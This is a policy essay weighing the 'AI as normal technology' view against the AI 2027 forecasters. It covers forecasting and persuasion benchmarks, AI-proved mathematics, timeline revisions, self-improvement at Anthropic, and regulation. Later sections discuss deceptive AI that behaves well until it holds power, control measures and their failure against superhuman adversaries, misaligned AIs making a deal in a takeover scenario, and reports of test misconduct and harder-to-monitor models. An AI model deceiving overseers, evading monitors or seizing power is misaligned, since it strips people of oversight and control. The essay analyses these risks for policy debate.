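The AI Futures Project answers the point that intelligence has no single scale with a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a person standing on top of a train is, in a sense, larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, the group says, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can settle whether he was smarter than Einstein.

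The parody rebuts the claim that "superintelligence" is incoherent, because a word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones. It does not answer the argument about power, because a jumbo jet is much larger than its pilot but still goes where the pilot takes it.

A harder problem is that a person working with an AI can always match the AI alone by doing whatever it recommends, even if the person adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If other work goes the same way, people will only be approving what the AI decides. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a person who must approve every decision tends either to approve without scrutiny or to lose out to a less safe competitor.

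Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because it rewards speed, which few real tasks do. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast parts with narrow tools and keep control of the overall system. They think people already perform close to the limit in many other areas, because the remaining errors come from chance in the events.

The AI Futures Project accepts that such a limit exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level. Evolution did not select people for accurate forecasting. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best forecasters possible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", a small group with much better records, and methods of combining forecasts then improved on individuals. This is a good reason to doubt that the limit is at the human level, but it doesn't show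 how much room for improvement remains. Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

### Forecasting against trained people

The forecasting prediction is about trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools. The forecasting site Metaculus runs the closest test, in which AI systems (bots) and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

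| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots fell further behind in early 2025 and then almost caught up. Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions in spring 2026, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a clear human lead or a smaller bot lead. In the summer, professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Choosing the best bots also made a large difference, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

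ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's AI.

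Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to that comparison. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams consistently beat individuals. Some questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, had little to do with geopolitics. So ForecastBench does not really meet the conditions of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

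Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the price they were given. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the finding is no evidence that people forecast better than AI systems.

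Markets can still be wrong. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters' predictions for 16 US Senate races on the eve of the November 2026 elections had an average error score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket. Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters had the lower error whichever party won there. Sixteen races are a small sample, and the company was evaluating its own forecasts. If the result holds up, an AI that only copied market prices would be less accurate than the best human teams.

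The prediction had held as of December 2026, since neither test shows AI meaningfully outperforming trained people. The reasoning behind it has held up less well. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Narayanan and Kapoor had thought human slowness irrelevant in most areas, but it seems to matter a good deal in forecasting, because there is always more to read.

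If chance limits accuracy to near the level of the best human teams, the bots should level off around zero; otherwise, they should soon pass it. The scores are consistent with either outcome, but superforecasters lean toward the second, at least for ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their benchmark there by 2028.

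### Persuasion at a real cost

The persuasion prediction is harder to test because it concerns people acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested how well language models could persuade people. Some tests only asked subjects whether they believed a claim, while others let them give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. The researchers acknowledged that their tests were not realistic social science. A fair test would compare AI with trained persuaders and ask subjects to give up something they would mind losing. Researchers cannot ethically arrange serious losses, though, so experiments will probably remain very different from the cases that matter most.

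Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that human persuaders have limited patience but treat this as a minor limitation, which it may not be. A fraudster can cultivate only a few victims at a time, while an AI could keep talking to millions of people for months. It could therefore do far more harm than any human persuader, even if it were no more convincing in a single conversation.

The condition about self-interest may also exclude the most likely way for AI to gain power. A manager who gives an AI agent access to the company's accounts to save money does not see this as a sacrifice. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, people could still hand over control for reasons that seem sensible to them.

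### Mathematics in 2026

The essay claims more broadly that AI will far surpass people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Mathematics has become the main challenge to this claim. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI that month.

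Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can cite language models' success with open mathematical problems as an example of AI far exceeding human performance. Proving theorems is research, and generations of the most capable people had failed to solve these problems. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, and this success helped change his mind.

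A defender can answer that mathematics resembles chess more than it resembles law or medicine. A computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt harms nobody, so thousands of agents can try at once. People also still contribute. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that fluid speeds can become infinite even without an outside force. Their result went further than OpenAI's agents had in September, and it is consistent with people using AI as a tool. Proving theorems is also only a capability, even on Amodei's list.

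The defense explains why AI succeeded in mathematics first, but it does not justify the word "few". Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about chance does not apply to mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, or to much of programming, where a computer can often test whether the code works. Their claim looks sound so far for elections and other events that depend heavily on chance, but it now looks wrong for tasks where a machine can easily check the answer, including a good part of the work of building better AI.

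## The dispute with AI 2027 over self-improvement, control and policy

If AI becomes very good at building AI, it could improve quickly even while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe this happening at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in *AI 2027*. AI takes over the company's coding and then its research, and each generation of AI helps build the next until one is superintelligent. The government and the military come to rely on these systems, partly because a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the company slows down and humanity survives. In the other, the United States and China each use a misaligned AI to defend against the other country, and the two AIs make a deal.

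### How the forecast dates have moved

When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published AI 2027, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, lists the medians of three AI 2027 authors, who helped write it. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

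| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2035 (Lifland) and 2033 (Larsen) |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
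| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters think it likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. People might still add something in both cases.

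The November 2026 revision followed an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR thinks Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project had found the world moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

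METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new dates depend on a very uncertain number. The forecasters had also pushed their medians back by two to four years in 2025 before bringing them forward again. But others share their alarm. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. All the AI Futures Project's current forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause would not prove them wrong.

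### Speed limits inside the laboratory

AI 2027 depends on AI spreading quickly only in AI companies, the government and the military. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies face little regulation, are skilled at using AI, and can adopt a new model as soon as they build it. For the government, the group cites a survey in which 51% of employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, it cites $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies in 2025, which the scenario had dated to late 2026. Neither figure measures whether AI makes important decisions in those institutions, so the argument is strongest for the companies.

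The AI Futures Project expects a company with superintelligence to use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think most of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design will not remove them. Both could be right about different obstacles. An AI might persuade an agency to approve a drug trial sooner, but the trial would still have to wait for patients to respond to the drug.

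In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also describe limits on the speed of AI research itself. Researchers tend to cluster around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet the transformer has dominated the field for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor tentatively suggest that AI research has this problem.

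It is unclear whether crowding would also slow AI agents doing research. A company could assign thousands of them to unfashionable ideas, which is hard to do with people who have careers to protect. But models trained on the same papers might all favor the same popular ideas.

Computing power is a firmer limit. A shortage of suitable chips once held neural networks back, and an AI system doing research would still need chips to test its ideas. The AI Futures Project has partly accepted this point. Its model now includes the training runs needed to turn better software into a better AI system, which makes a very fast takeoff to superintelligence less likely.

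Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI. They therefore expect automation to increase gradually and doubt that recursive self-improvement will begin at a single moment. The AI Futures Project agrees that it won't, but replies that continuous progress can still be very fast. This is a good reply, because institutions can fall behind fast, continuous progress as easily as they can fall behind a sudden jump.

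### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan returned to the question in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. He said the normal technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work.

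His main reason is that people treat four kinds of progress as one: self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence. None of them implies the others. "Self-improvement" could mean that a model generates small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, as older software already did. It could also mean that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI.

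Narayanan thinks the first kind could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because a computer can measure speed and efficiency. Creativity is much harder to test. He suggests that people improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, so they can sleep on it and return better prepared, and that current AI systems cannot do this. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

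Even a much better model would face the obstacles to adoption. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks AI is not reducing that work. He also reports that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

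Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI increased their output about fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

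Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude made the program about three times faster, and by April 2026 a newer version of Claude made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

Claude has also begun to do more open-ended research. One experiment tested how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

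Judgment about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and another AI judged that Claude proposed a better next step 64% of the time. When the researchers had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. This supports Narayanan's view that people still contribute judgment, though Claude's score on the wrong-turn cases had risen from 51% to 64% in about five months.

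Anthropic doubts that the missing judgment will hold AI back much. It argues that great insights arrive years apart and that most progress comes from trying things, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Amdahl's law can quantify the disagreement. Under this rule from computing, the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did a third of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. If people kept only 5% of the work, it could go 20 times as fast. Narayanan's figure of one third is for software engineering in general, while Anthropic thinks setting directions is a single-digit percentage of its own work.

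Anthropic has a financial interest in this picture, as Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Yet Anthropic also reports facts that suggest slower progress, including that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It agrees with Narayanan that self-improvement would not immediately change how factories, markets or elections work, but its evidence on the speed of research inside the laboratory fits AI 2027 better.

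Narayanan had conceded an exception for self-improvement before the keynote. In the original essay, he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods were "arbitrarily sped up". A month later, in *AGI is not a milestone*, they allowed that self-improvement could cause some discontinuities. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan had made the exception part of his first claim.

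In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the world. The AI 2027 authors agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI.

Both teams also thought that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 make that prediction look too cautious.

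### Misalignment as a "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected imperfect measurements. Better measurements then settled the matter. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor think more observation is unlikely to settle the risk of nuclear war, because it depends on events that have not yet happened.

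Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment fits this description because the best-known story about it, in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them, relies on doubtful assumptions. They reply that a robot this literal would fail much earlier, perhaps by stealing paperclips when someone sent it to the store, and its owners would shut it down. A deceptive AI might instead behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They regard deception as an important engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

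The AI Futures Project denies that nuclear war is any different, since someone who knew the future would put its probability at 0% or 100% too. Forecasters also disagree widely about it. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, even though nobody has a precise model of how it might do so.

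The group's second objection is that waiting for proof can be disastrous. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic. Others thought this required too many unproven assumptions, since most alarming predictions fail. By the time the evidence that would have convinced them arrived, it was too late to prepare. COVID is a favorable example for the group, because epidemics had happened before and this one was already growing. Still, the asteroid YR4 supports a similar conclusion. Astronomers kept measuring it because it might have hit Earth, and when research can settle whether a risk is real, there is good reason to fund it quickly.

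Narayanan and Kapoor want more research, and they make reducing uncertainty a central aim of policy. Their distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but not for deciding how much a government should prepare before the results arrive.

### Control without alignment

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem especially hard. They rely on methods that engineers already use for other dangerous or unreliable systems. Auditors test an AI before and during its use. Monitoring software alerts a person when the AI behaves unexpectedly. Under "least privilege", each system gets only the access it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system if it crosses a set limit.

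Narayanan and Kapoor place most defenses outside the model because a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email might be marketing or part of a fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person, an obedient AI or a misaligned AI wrote the message.

The AI Futures Project thinks such safeguards will work for weak AI but fail against a far more capable adversary. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password will stop most attackers but not Mossad. Spy agencies therefore also check that their own employees are loyal, which the group compares to alignment. The group values control mainly as a way to buy time, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive.

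This objection depends on the disputed question of whether a superintelligent AI acting alone can outmatch people who use AI. If it can, Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards lose much of their value. The AI Futures Project also cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as evidence that companies may not test AI as patiently as Narayanan and Kapoor assume in their paperclip argument.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on serious misconduct by an AI model during a test, and in December it reported that leading models were becoming harder to monitor. The second finding is more troubling for Narayanan and Kapoor because monitoring is one of their main safeguards.

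The two teams agree on much in practice. In the joint essay, they say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. Narayanan went further in his keynote, saying that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He would rather use politics to prevent that future than accept it and hope for alignment.

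### Resilience, nonproliferation and a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience to shocks that nobody can predict. Many of the measures they propose would help in almost any future, such as protecting the free press, building expertise in government, requiring companies to report incidents, and shielding whistleblowers. They also favor competition between AI companies, open models that anyone can download, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these last measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

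The rival policy is nonproliferation, which includes licenses for building powerful models, export controls and bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would be very hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave society dependent on a few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly expose every product built on it.

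Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise often fails. Spreading AI widely protects people against concentrated power but could release a superintelligence. Confining AI to a few companies reduces that risk but concentrates power. A mix of the two policies might protect against neither danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

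The AI Futures Project calls part of this argument a strawman, since it doesn't propose to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It says most real proposals would restrict those companies or bind countries by treaty, which could reduce the concentration of power and the risk from misalignment. It also doubts that wider access makes a crisis easier to manage, noting that a government can enforce sanctions more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. These are good replies to the claim that reducing concentration of power always conflicts with reducing misalignment risk, but they don't solve the problem of enforcement. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of a verified pause, concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

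Members of both teams nevertheless support independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and openness about how companies build AI. They agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies.

They would find it much harder to agree on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would have to decide which systems had crossed a threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and decide before anyone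 used those systems. The precursor traits give officials something more definite to look for, but they extend the ban to systems that are not superintelligent.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban targets a specific danger, as Toner recommends, but lawmakers would still have to specify how much automation is too much, since Anthropic's engineers already use Claude to write most of the code for its successors.
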